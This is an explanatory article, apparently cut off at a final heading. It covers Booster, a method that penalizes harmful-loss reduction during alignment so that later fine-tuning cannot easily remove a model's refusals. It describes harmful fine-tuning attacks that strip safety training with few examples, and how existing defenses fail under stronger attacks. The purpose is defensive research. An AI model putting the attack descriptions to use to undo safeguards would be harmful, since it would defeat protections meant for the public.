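# Penalizing harmful-loss reduction during alignment as a defense against harmful fine-tuning

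## Harmful fine-tuning and defenses applied during alignment

Penalizing harmful-loss reduction is a method of training a language model to keep refusing harmful requests even after later training on other data. A company can train a model to refuse, but a customer who fine-tunes it (continues its training on a smaller dataset) can remove the refusals with a handful of examples. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone does this deliberately, using data that includes harmful requests with compliant answers. To defend against this, the developer simulates a training step on harmful data during alignment (safety training), measures how much more likely that step would make harmful answers, and penalizes the model for the change. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced the best-known version.

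### Two stages of training

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service train a model in two stages. The first stage, alignment, happens once, before any customer arrives. The provider takes a raw model, which only continues text, and trains it to refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. The simplest technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce written example answers. Many providers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer.

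In the fine-tuning stage, a customer uploads a file of example requests and answers, such as a law firm's contract summaries or a shop's customer-service replies. The provider trains the aligned model on this file and gives the customer access to the result. The provider does not repeat the expensive safety training afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) points out that the provider implicitly assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

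Safety training often does not survive fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through the company's public interface, for less than 20 US cents. The resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the 10 examples did not cover. Safety training had used thousands or millions of examples, but 100 or fewer harmful ones were enough to undo most of it in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2. Two further experiments suggested that the problem was not just careless screening of fine-tuning data. Ten examples with no toxic content, written to make obedience the model's first priority, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less.

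### What happens in a training step

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit its training data. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, write for a single example as a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer:

$$\ell_w(x,y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_w(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here x is the request, y is an answer of L tokens, and π is the probability that a model with weights w assigns to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The harmful loss, h(w), is this loss averaged over harmful requests with compliant answers. It is low when the model assigns those answers a high probability.

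The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights in the opposite direction lowers the loss fastest. In one training step, the software computes the gradient g on a small batch of examples and updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t)$$

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. Most work in this field uses AdamW instead of the plain update. AdamW is an optimizer that rescales each weight's movement using running averages of its recent gradients and shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

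Most of it also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Microsoft uses LoRA in its fine-tuning service because it makes training faster and cheaper. The alternative, full-parameter fine-tuning, updates every weight.

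The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so one harmful example among ten still pushes the weights toward compliance with harmful requests. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2 model on harmful data alone and, separately, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences to be labeled positive or negative. Training on the harmful data sharply lowered the harmful loss on both training and held-out harmful examples, and the model began to give harmful answers. Training on SST-2 raised the harmful loss slightly and left the model's behavior almost unchanged.

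The paper concludes that steps on harmful data are the root cause of the damage. The evidence supports this for a mixture of SST-2 and harmful examples, but it does not explain the Alpaca and Dolly results, where no example was harmful. SST-2 calls for one-word answers, and training on long, helpful replies may well disturb refusals in a way that training on sentiment labels does not. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict.

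One explanation for why so few steps of harmful fine-tuning suffice is that alignment is shallow, meaning that it mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer (reviewed in Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*). An attacker may then need only a small change to the weights that replaces an opening apology with an opening agreement.

### What the attacker and the defender control

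The usual threat model gives the attacker control of the uploaded data and nothing else. The attacker mixes harmful examples into a normal dataset, so that a fraction p of its n examples are harmful and the rest belong to some legitimate task. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the mixture as

$$D_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,D_B + p\,D_H$$

where D_B is the benign task data and D_H the harmful data. The attacker wants a model that performs the stated task well and also complies with harmful requests. Good task performance is part of the attack, because a provider who checks only that will notice nothing. The "attacker" may also be an innocent customer who has failed to clean a dataset.

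The defender is the provider, who controls only the alignment stage. It has an alignment dataset that pairs harmful requests with safe answers, such as a request for bomb-making instructions followed by an apology and a refusal. It also has a harmful dataset that pairs similar requests with compliant answers, which it uses to simulate the attack. Both datasets come from public collections. The defender never sees the user's data and doesn't know p or n. Huang and colleagues also assume that nobody can reliably separate the harmful examples in that data from the benign ones.

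A company that runs its own fine-tuning service could also defend the model during fine-tuning, so restricting itself to alignment is partly a choice. Nguyen and colleagues assume the defender controls both stages, and their defense lowers the weight of suspicious examples during fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot control what happens after release, so it has to apply its defenses beforehand. The attacker chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of steps.

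### Why defend during alignment

Akram and colleagues argue that screening uploads is not enough, because a filter can miss paraphrased or disguised harmful examples, and privacy rules or contracts may forbid a provider from inspecting everything. Even a filter that caught every harmful example would pass the benign datasets that weaken refusals.

A provider can instead change the fine-tuning itself. Lisa, for example, alternates between training on the user's data and training on alignment data. A provider can also test or repair the model after fine-tuning. Microsoft has described an automatic check that blocks deployment when a fine-tuned model's outputs score above set thresholds in categories such as violence and self-harm. Blocking a model protects the public but leaves an innocent customer without a fine-tuned model. Repair avoids that problem, but the provider may not know which examples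 caused the harm or how they changed the weights.

Defenses at both of these points also add computation to every request. A defense in the alignment stage adds it only once, and Huang and colleagues note that one aligned model can serve as the starting point for millions of fine-tuning jobs. Even a method that multiplies the computation needed for alignment several times over therefore adds little per job when the model is used that widely. The customer's side of the service does not change. Alignment-stage defenses are also the only kind that remain in place when people download the weights, and a provider can still add a filter or a final check.

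The drawback is that the provider must fix the defense before it knows the attack and can't adjust it afterward. One set of training parameters has to serve for every p, n and learning rate that may follow. Nguyen and colleagues call this alignment static and warn that it may not withstand many fine-tuning steps or a high learning rate. The weakness is inherent in the approach, because enough steps can overcome any finite resistance to a single step.

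### The state of attacks and defenses

Tests from 2026 support this warning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching for the most damaging settings of each attack that preserved most of the model's general ability. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which scores a reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing it is. All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under their most damaging attack. The same team rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses, including Booster, and found that they mostly failed at full attack strength but helped somewhat against a much weaker attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found that existing alignment-stage defenses offer little protection against full-parameter fine-tuning.

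These attackers had far more freedom than a customer of a fine-tuning service, so the results do not establish how well a defense would work on such a service. But these services are becoming less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Customers who move to open-weight models will set their own learning rates.

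### The common test bed

Huang and colleagues evaluated Booster in a setting taken largely from earlier work on Lisa and on Vaccine, a defense that perturbs the model's hidden activations during alignment. They started with Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and aligned it themselves. The harmful requests and answers came from BeaverTails, a public collection of question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. The harmful examples in the attack differed from those the defender held, but both sets came from the same distribution.

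| Setting | Alignment stage | Fine-tuning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 5,000 alignment examples; Booster also uses 5,000 harmful ones | n = 1,000 user examples, of which p = 0.1 harmful |
| Epochs | 20 | 20 |
| Batch size | 10 | 10 |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 5e-4 | 1e-5 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Trained weights | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 32 |

The default attack therefore contains 100 harmful examples, and the model trains on each 20 times. The fine-tuning learning rate is one-fiftieth of the alignment rate, which makes this a fairly gentle attack.

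The user's legitimate task is usually SST-2. The other tasks are AGNEWS (sorting news items by topic), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions). For AlpacaEval, only 700 training examples were available, and training ran for 100 epochs.

Two measurements taken after fine-tuning summarize each run. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a moderation model classes as unsafe, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues compute it on 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails test set. With that sample size, sampling error alone is about one percentage point when the score is near 10, so gaps of a point or two between methods are weak evidence of a real difference. Fine-tuning accuracy measures how well the model does the user's own task. For SST-2 and AGNEWS it is the share of correct labels, and for GSM8K it is the share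 of correct final answers. For AlpacaEval, a ChatGPT model judges how helpful the answers are, and these figures are much noisier because the test has only 122 items.

The SFT baseline uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning in both stages, with no defense. Its harmful score is 1.3 after fine-tuning on SST-2 with no harmful examples, 33.7 at the default p = 0.1, and 61.7 at p = 0.2. Its SST-2 accuracy is 93.1% at p = 0.1, higher than the 81.5% it reaches after fine-tuning on clean data, so a provider looking only at task accuracy would see no sign of an attack.

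These defenses are tested in convenient and somewhat narrow settings. Li and colleagues observe that most studies draw the attacker's harmful data from the same distribution as the defender's, and that all of them align the model by SFT alone, whereas commercial models usually go through reinforcement learning too. Results are also hard to compare across papers. *SafeTuneBed* surveyed 24 recent defenses and found that more than 60% used a combination of datasets that no other method used.

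## The penalty on harmful-loss reduction and how it is trained

### The observation behind Booster

Huang and colleagues developed Booster after comparing fine-tuning on harmful data with fine-tuning on SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences. Only the harmful data lowered the harmful loss and raised the harmful score, and the loss fell even on harmful examples that the model had never trained on. A defender can therefore use its own harmful dataset to estimate the effect of the attacker's data, at least when the two datasets are similar. If the model had only memorized the attacker's answers, its loss on other harmful answers would have stayed about the same, and a defender with different examples could have learned little about the attack.

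Huang and colleagues call one gradient step on harmful data a "harmful perturbation". A provider that cannot tell harmful examples from benign ones cannot prevent these steps during fine-tuning, but it can look for weights from which each step does less damage. In slides from March 2025, Huang drew an ideal curve, labeled as imaginary, for a model that learns nothing harmful from these steps. In the paper, Huang and colleagues aim only to make the harmful loss fall more slowly.

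The experiment does not prove that a slower fall in loss will preserve refusals, and only tests on defended models can show whether it does. Loss and harmful score moved together when the researchers switched datasets, but they might not in a model trained specifically to keep the loss from falling. If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, even a small fall in the loss over the whole answer could undo them.

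Because training on SST-2 slightly raised the harmful loss, Huang and colleagues also suggest that a provider might align the model so that benign fine-tuning raises it sharply, offsetting the training steps on harmful examples. They did not pursue this idea, which would require the provider to guess what kind of benign data customers will use.

### The objective

During alignment, Booster looks for the weights w that minimize

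$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert \nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The first term, f(w), is the alignment loss, the cross-entropy loss on the safe answers in the alignment dataset. Lowering it teaches the model to refuse. When λ = 0, only this term remains, and the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The rest of the formula measures how much a step on harmful data would help an attacker. ∇h(w) is the gradient of the harmful loss, and ‖∇h(w)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a vector of length 1. Subtracting α times this vector from w temporarily moves the weights a distance α in the direction that reduces harmful loss fastest, which is the simulated harmful step. The square brackets contain the drop in harmful loss, calculated as the loss before the step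 minus the loss after it. Multiplying this drop by λ gives the attenuation penalty. Huang and colleagues use λ = 5 and α = 0.1 by default.

By a rough calculation, the simulated step of length 0.1 is about as long as two or three of the real attack's 2,000 steps. The calculation assumes that LoRA corrects two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. At rank 32, that makes about 16.8 million trainable weights, so a step of length 0.1 changes a typical weight by about 0.000024. One AdamW step at the default fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 usually changes each weight by at most about 0.00001.

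The simulation is simpler than the attack in other ways. It uses a purely harmful batch, whereas the attacker's batches are mostly benign, and it always starts from the current weights of the model being aligned. The defender assumes that weights that resist a short step will also resist the many steps that follow, even though each of those starts from slightly different weights.

### Why the step has a fixed length

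Huang and colleagues do not explain why they divide the gradient by its length, but doing so keeps the simulated attack step at length α on every batch throughout training. If Booster used an ordinary gradient step, whose length is proportional to that of the gradient, the simulated attack would weaken whenever training made the harmful gradient smaller, and a batch with an unusually large gradient would move the weights much further than intended.

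A fixed length is also closer to what an attacker's optimizer does, because AdamW rescales its steps so that they don't shrink much when all the gradients shrink together. The match is imperfect, because AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, while Booster divides the whole gradient by one number. In Huang and colleagues' published code, that number is the length of the gradient over all trainable weights, plus 0.0000001 to prevent division by zero.

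### Why the penalty targets the drop

A simpler defense would reward a high harmful loss, which makes the model unlikely to produce harmful answers. TAR, which another group released about a month before Booster, rewards a high harmful loss after simulated harmful steps. Huang and colleagues tried a similar term first, but training became very unstable. The harmful loss exploded, and the model ended up repeating a single word in answer to any prompt.

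Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which helps explain this failure. Every tenfold cut in a token's probability adds about 2.3 to the loss, and the probability can always go lower. The alignment loss cannot fall below zero, so once it is small, the optimizer can improve the total much more by raising the harmful loss than by improving the refusals. Harmful answers consist largely of ordinary fluent English, so the optimizer can make them improbable by damaging the model's ability to write English.

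A high harmful loss is also weak protection. Ordinary safety training already raises the loss, because a model that has learned to refuse assigns a low probability to compliant answers, but harmful fine-tuning quickly lowers the loss again. The defender therefore needs to slow this decrease.

Adding a constant to the harmful loss at every point would leave the drop, and therefore the penalty, unchanged, so making harmful answers uniformly less likely does not reduce the penalty. For the same reason, the penalty cannot teach a model to refuse. A model that complied with every harmful request would have a low harmful loss with little room to fall, so its penalty would be close to zero. Refusals have to come from f(w), and the penalty affects only how easily later training can undo them.

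The drop has no strict lower limit either. A step that is too long can overshoot a low point of the harmful loss and end at a higher loss than it started from. The drop is then negative, and the optimizer can reduce the objective by making the overshoot worse. A small α makes this less likely.

### One training step

Each step of alignment with Booster goes as follows.

1. The software draws a batch from the alignment dataset and a batch from the harmful dataset.
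2. It computes the gradient of the alignment loss, ∇f(w), on the first batch.
3. It computes the gradient of the harmful loss, ∇h(w), on the second batch.
4. It moves the weights temporarily to w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ and computes the harmful gradient again there, on the same harmful batch. This gives ∇h(w′).
5. It combines the three gradients and updates the model from the original weights w, discarding the temporary move.

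The update in the last stage is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left\{\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda\left[\nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h(w'_t)\right]\right\}$$

The experiments use AdamW instead of this plain update. Each step computes three gradients instead of one, so alignment takes about three times as long as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Each update subtracts ηλ∇h(w), which lowers the harmful loss as an attacker's update would. It also adds ηλ∇h(w′), which raises the harmful loss using the gradient at the point where the simulated attack ended. Because w and w′ are close together, the two terms nearly cancel. The penalty affects training only through their difference, which reflects how the slope of the harmful loss changed over the simulated step.

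Both gradients must come from the same batch. Gradients from two different batches vary randomly because the examples differ, and that variation could easily be larger than the change caused by moving the weights a distance of 0.1. Using the same examples in both computations cancels much of the variation, which makes the effect of the move easier to see.

### Second derivatives and the first-order approximation

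The update above only approximates the gradient of the objective. A small change in w affects the moved weights w′ both by shifting the starting point of the simulated step and by changing the step's direction, since the harmful gradient is different at the new starting point. Calculating the change in direction requires second derivatives of the loss, because the direction is itself given by a gradient.

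Let g be the harmful gradient at w, and u = g/‖g‖ its direction. The Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives of the harmful loss at w, with one row and one column per weight. By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the drop is

$$\nabla h(w) - \left[I - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert g\rVert}\,H\left(I - uu^{\top}\right)\right]\nabla h(w')$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and I − uuᵀ removes the part of a vector that lies along u. The expression in square brackets describes how w′ responds to a small change in w and contains the Hessian, H. For 16.8 million trainable weights, H would have about 280 trillion entries.

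Booster replaces the whole square bracket with the identity matrix I. It treats the simulated step as a fixed displacement that does not change with w, and so approximates the gradient as ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′). On their project page, Huang and colleagues attribute this shortcut to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method for training models to learn new tasks from a few examples. For each of many practice tasks, MAML takes a temporary gradient step and measures the loss after it. It then adjusts the starting weights to lower that loss. MAML aims for a model that is easy to fine-tune on any task, whereas Booster aims for one that is hard to fine-tune on harmful data. Both methods have to differentiate through a simulated training step, so their exact gradients include the Hessian.

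Computing the exact gradient does not require storing the full Hessian. Finn and colleagues explain that standard software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector with one additional backward pass, the part of the computation that produces gradients. Their first-order version omits this pass. In image classification, it performed nearly as well as the full method and made the network computation roughly 33% faster. Omitting the pass introduces an error, though. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) analyzes this error and identifies when it does not affect convergence.

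Those results concern MAML, whose temporary step is an ordinary gradient step without normalization. The approximation should be more accurate in Booster, as the formula shows. The omitted part is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\lVert g\rVert}\,H\left(I - uu^{\top}\right)\nabla h(w')$$

After a short step, the harmful gradient still points almost in its old direction u. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the component along u, so the Hessian acts only on a small perpendicular remainder. As the step gets shorter, the difference that Booster keeps shrinks in proportion to α, while the omitted part shrinks in proportion to α².

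An ordinary gradient step would not have this advantage. If Booster moved the weights by −αg, the square bracket would be I − αH, and the shortcut would omit αH∇h(w′). For a small α, this term is about as large as the difference that remains, so the shortcut's gradient would have roughly the right direction but half the right length. The defender could correct for that by doubling λ, but normalization avoids the problem.

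The approximation is still poor where the harmful gradient is very small. There, the gradient's direction can change a lot within a distance of 0.1, and dividing by a small ‖g‖ makes the omitted part large. The penalty tends to favor small harmful gradients, so training could move the model toward parameters where the approximation is less reliable. Huang and colleagues do not compare their update with the exact gradient, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

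Booster is called "first-order" because it computes its update using only gradients. The update still contains some second-order information, because the difference between two nearby gradients measures the curvature of the loss. For a small α, ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) is approximately αHu, so Booster estimates the effect of the Hessian H along the direction u without computing a second derivative.

### A one-parameter example

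A model with a single weight makes the arithmetic visible. Let its harmful loss be

$$h(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$$

which is lowest at w = 2, where the model is most likely to give harmful answers. Suppose that w = 0 and α = 0.1.

The harmful loss at w = 0 is 2, and its gradient, w − 2, is −2. Dividing the gradient by its length gives −1, so the simulated step moves the weight to 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1. At w = 0.1, the harmful loss is ½ × 1.9² = 1.805 and the gradient is −1.9. The step lowers the harmful loss by 0.195, so with λ = 5 the penalty adds 0.975 to the objective.

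The penalty contributes the following gradient to the update:

$$5 \times \left[-2 - (-1.9)\right] = -0.5$$

If we ignore the alignment loss, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a new weight of 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. From there, another simulated step would lower the harmful loss from 1.90125 to 1.71125. That drop of 0.19 is smaller than the previous 0.195, as intended.

But the weight has moved toward 2. The penalty has reduced what an attacker could gain from one step, and in doing so has lowered the harmful loss itself from 2 to about 1.9, for reasons the next section explains. If the penalty were the only term in the objective, training would move the weight all the way to 2, where a harmful step could not lower the harmful loss further because the model already complies.

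The alignment loss prevents this. Suppose it pushes the weight away from 2, with a gradient of 1 at w = 0. The combined gradient is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the update moves the weight to −0.05, rather than to −0.1 as it would without the penalty. The harmful loss still rises, as it does in ordinary safety training, but only about half as much.

The same example shows why rewarding a high harmful loss is dangerous. If −5h(w) replaces the penalty, the gradient at w = 0 is 10, and the first update moves the weight to −1. The gradient there is 15, so the second update moves the weight further, to −2.5. The harmful loss rises from 2 to 4.5 to about 10.1, and the steps keep growing. A language model's loss does not have this simple shape, but it also has no upper bound. The penalty on the drop, by contrast, contributes the same −0.5 to the gradient at every w below 2.

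The first-order approximation is exact in this example because there is only one weight. The simulated step can only go up or down, and a small change in w doesn't change its direction, so the term that the approximation omits is zero. Differentiating the drop by hand therefore gives the same −0.1 as subtracting the two gradients. With millions of weights, a small change in the weights can change the step's direction, so the update is only approximate.

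### Earlier uses of similar terms

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that three earlier papers used similar terms to solve other problems. The closest problem is removing backdoors, hidden triggers that make an image classifier output a label of the attacker's choice. As with harmful fine-tuning, a little further training can bring back the unwanted behavior. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained models whose backdoors seemed to have been removed. They used five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. For two of the best removal methods, the trigger's success rate recovered by about 82% and 85% on average.

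The remedy from Min and colleagues also uses a temporary normalized step. At each training step, the method moves the weights a fixed distance toward the original backdoored model. It computes the gradient there on a mixture of clean images and correctly labeled images with a reconstructed trigger, then applies that gradient to the unmoved weights. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, the trigger worked only 4.55% of the time after the retraining attack. Min and colleagues could step toward a known set of bad weights, but a provider defending against a future customer has no such target, so Booster takes its direction from the harmful gradient. The backdoor method also minimizes the loss at the moved weights, whereas Booster minimizes the difference between two losses.

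The second precursor is an attack method. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Attackers often design these images on a model they own and then use them against a model they cannot inspect, where many of them fail. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) makes the images more reliable by repeatedly shifting them in the direction that most weakens the attack and then improving the attack from the shifted position. The finished image keeps working under small shifts, so it depends less on the details of one model. Against Google's commercial image-recognition service, targeted attacks improved by 22% over the method used for comparison. The method temporarily shifts the input and never changes the weights, so it resembles Booster only in optimizing from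 a deliberately displaced point.

The mathematics of Booster is closest to that of Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*. They wanted image classifiers to do better on new images, and they added a penalty on the length of the gradient of the ordinary training loss:

$$L(w) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert$$

When the gradient is small, small changes in the weights hardly change the loss, and many researchers associate such flat regions with better performance on new data. The exact gradient of this penalty contains the Hessian. Zhao and colleagues avoided computing it by taking the difference between the gradients before and after one normalized step uphill. Booster uses a similar approximation but steps downhill. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Zhao and colleagues' method reduced one network's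 error rate from 18.99% to 16.02%.

Zhao and colleagues also explain that if the temporary step is too long, the difference between the gradients no longer reflects the curvature at the starting point, and if it is too short, the gradients are almost identical and their difference becomes imprecise. The same applies to α in Booster, which for short steps approximately penalizes the length of the harmful gradient. But Zhao and colleagues flatten the same loss they minimize, whereas Booster flattens the harmful loss while minimizing the alignment loss. These two goals conflict because learning to refuse normally makes harmful answers less likely, which raises the harmful loss.

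## What the penalty does to the model's loss and gradients

For a short simulated step, the attenuation penalty is nearly proportional to the length of the harmful gradient. Reducing the penalty makes the harmful loss change little when the weights move, which is the intended defense. As a side effect, it also holds down the harmful loss itself, as in the one-weight example. Huang and colleagues measured this effect and called it a "strange phenomenon", but did not derive it. It follows from a Taylor expansion of their formula, which approximates the harmful loss near the current weights using its derivatives there.

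### The penalty for a short step

As before, g is the harmful gradient at w, u = g/‖g‖ is its direction, and H is the Hessian. The number uᵀHu is the curvature along u, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weights move in that direction. After the simulated step, the harmful loss is approximately

$$h(w-\alpha u) \approx h(w) - \alpha\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,u^{\top}Hu$$

so the drop is

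$$h(w) - h(w-\alpha u) \approx \alpha\lVert g\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,u^{\top}Hu$$

The term α‖g‖ is the slope multiplied by the distance, and the curvature term corrects for the change in slope. Where the curvature is positive, the slope flattens during the step, so the loss falls by slightly less than α‖g‖. In the one-weight example, the gradient has length 2 and the curvature is 1, so the two terms give 0.2 − 0.005 = 0.195, which is the exact drop.

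When α is small, the α‖g‖ term dominates and the penalty is about λα‖g‖, where g is the harmful gradient. With the default λ = 5 and α = 0.1, Booster adds roughly half the length of that gradient to the alignment loss. This approximation links Booster to the gradient-norm penalty for image classifiers, a connection Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

The update has the same interpretation. The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hu, so the gradient of α‖g‖ is αHu, which is also the approximate value of Booster's difference of gradients. To leading order, then, Booster's shortcut does reduce the length of the harmful gradient. The term it omits is approximately

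$$-\frac{\alpha^2}{\lVert g\rVert}\,H\left(I-uu^{\top}\right)Hu$$

This term is at most α‖H‖/‖g‖ times as long as αHu, where ‖H‖ is the magnitude of the strongest curvature in any direction. By this measure, the shortcut becomes less accurate during training only if the gradient shrinks faster than the curvature. Huang and colleagues don't report the size of the gradient or the curvature.

### Flatness as a small slope

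Nguyen and colleagues arrive at the same penalty from a different starting point. They look for weights in a flat region of the harmful loss, and they define sharpness as the gap between the current harmful loss and the lowest harmful loss within a distance ρ:

$$h(w) - \min_{\lVert w'-w\rVert \le \rho} h(w')$$

They estimate the minimum with one normalized gradient step of length ρ = 0.1, which turns the definition into Booster's penalty with its default α. Unlike Booster's update, theirs adjusts λ at every step.

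A region that is flat in this sense has a small slope but can still have strong curvature. The curvature term in the expansion has a minus sign, so if two models have the same slope, the one with more positive curvature along u has the lower penalty. Negative curvature raises the penalty because the slope then steepens as the weights descend. The penalty therefore gives some protection against a flat region that becomes steep nearby, but only if it does so within a distance of 0.1, or about two or three steps of the standard attack. Steepening beyond that distance on the attacker's path does not affect the penalty.

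### Why harmful loss stays low

Using αHu for the penalty's contribution, one plain gradient update moves the weights by −η(∇f + λαHu). Multiplying this movement by the harmful gradient gives the approximate change in harmful loss:

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\,\lVert g\rVert\left(u^{\top}\nabla f + \lambda\alpha\,u^{\top}Hu\right)$$

This formula follows directly from Huang and colleagues' update rule, though they do not state it. If the curvature along u is positive, the penalty alone lowers the harmful loss. This is like being in a bowl, where the sides are less steep near the bottom, so reaching a gentler slope means going down. Near the top of a hill, where the curvature is negative, the gentler slope lies uphill, so the penalty would raise the harmful loss.

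There is some reason to expect positive curvature. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and then converts these scores to probabilities. The cross-entropy loss never curves downward as a function of the logits, so negative curvature can only come from how the logits depend on the weights. That dependence is complicated in a large network, so the argument suggests positive curvature but does not prove it.

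The alignment loss works in the opposite direction. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making a refusal more likely usually makes a compliant answer less likely. In that case uᵀ∇f is negative, and the alignment part of the update raises the harmful loss. The harmful loss stays level when the two effects cancel:

$$-u^{\top}\nabla f = \lambda\alpha\,u^{\top}Hu$$

Nothing else in the objective opposes the penalty's pull toward compliance. AdamW rescales the update, which changes the size of both effects, but they still oppose each other.

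When the factor in front of the parentheses, the harmful gradient's norm ‖g‖, is small, no small movement of the weights changes the harmful loss much. This makes it harder for an attacker to lower the harmful loss, and also harder for the provider to raise it through safety training.

### Harmful loss during alignment

Huang and colleagues recorded both losses over the 10,000 alignment steps, measuring harmful loss on the harmful data that Booster uses for its simulation.

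| Alignment steps | Alignment loss, SFT | Alignment loss, Booster | Harmful loss, SFT | Harmful loss, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.284 | 1.284 | 1.582 | 1.582 |
| 6,000 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 4.415 | 1.770 |
| 8,000 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 4.191 | 1.699 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 3.920 | 1.736 |

Ordinary safety training raised harmful loss from 1.582 to 3.920, while Booster raised it only to 1.736. The Booster model still learned the safe answers almost as well, with an alignment loss close to zero. Most of that learning happened in the first 1,000 steps, when alignment loss fell from 1.284 to 0.323 and harmful loss barely changed, from 1.582 to 1.572.

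The losses are averages per token, so a loss of 1.582 corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for each token of a harmful answer, given the tokens before it. Booster reduced this probability to about 18%, while ordinary safety training reduced it to about 2%. Nguyen and colleagues expect the alignment loss to keep harmful loss high in a model with this kind of penalty, but in Booster's case the alignment loss barely raised it.

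Despite its low harmful loss, the Booster model rarely complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on SST-2 with no harmful examples. Its harmful score was 1.9, close to the SFT baseline's 1.3. This may be because refusing depends mostly on the first few tokens, whereas harmful loss averages over the whole answer. A model could give a compliant opening a very low probability and still predict the rest of the answer well once given that opening. Huang and colleagues do not break the loss down by position, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, Booster may offer little protection against a user who can write the first words of the model's reply.

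The paper conjectures that smoothing the harmful loss also changes how safety training generalizes to it, so that lowering the alignment loss no longer raises the harmful loss as much. A version of this effect appears in the formula for Δh, where a smaller ‖g‖ weakens the effect of every alignment step on harmful loss. The formula also includes the penalty's direct effect of lowering harmful loss. Both effects would keep harmful loss low, and the recorded losses don't show which matters more. Recording uᵀ∇f and uᵀHu during alignment could show this.

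### Harmful loss during the attack

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on SST-2 with 10% harmful examples and plotted their losses over 2,000 steps. The SFT model's harmful loss started high and fell steeply. Booster's started much lower but fell slowly, and it ended well above the SFT model's. The curves looked much the same on harmful examples that neither model had trained on. Over the same steps, the SFT model's harmful score climbed and still seemed to be rising at the end, while Booster's changed little.

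The crossing of the harmful-loss curves is more convincing evidence than the slow fall in Booster's loss. The SFT model was less likely than Booster to give the harmful answers before the attack, but more likely to give them after both models trained on the same attack data. The difference in starting points cannot explain this reversal, because it favored the SFT model. The slow fall is weaker evidence because Booster's harmful loss started lower and had less room to fall. Even an undefended model that already complied with harmful requests would show a slow decline.

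Harmful loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand an attack. The aligned model that failed had the higher harmful loss before fine-tuning, so a provider comparing the two aligned models on this number alone would have chosen it.

### How an unlikely answer can have a small gradient

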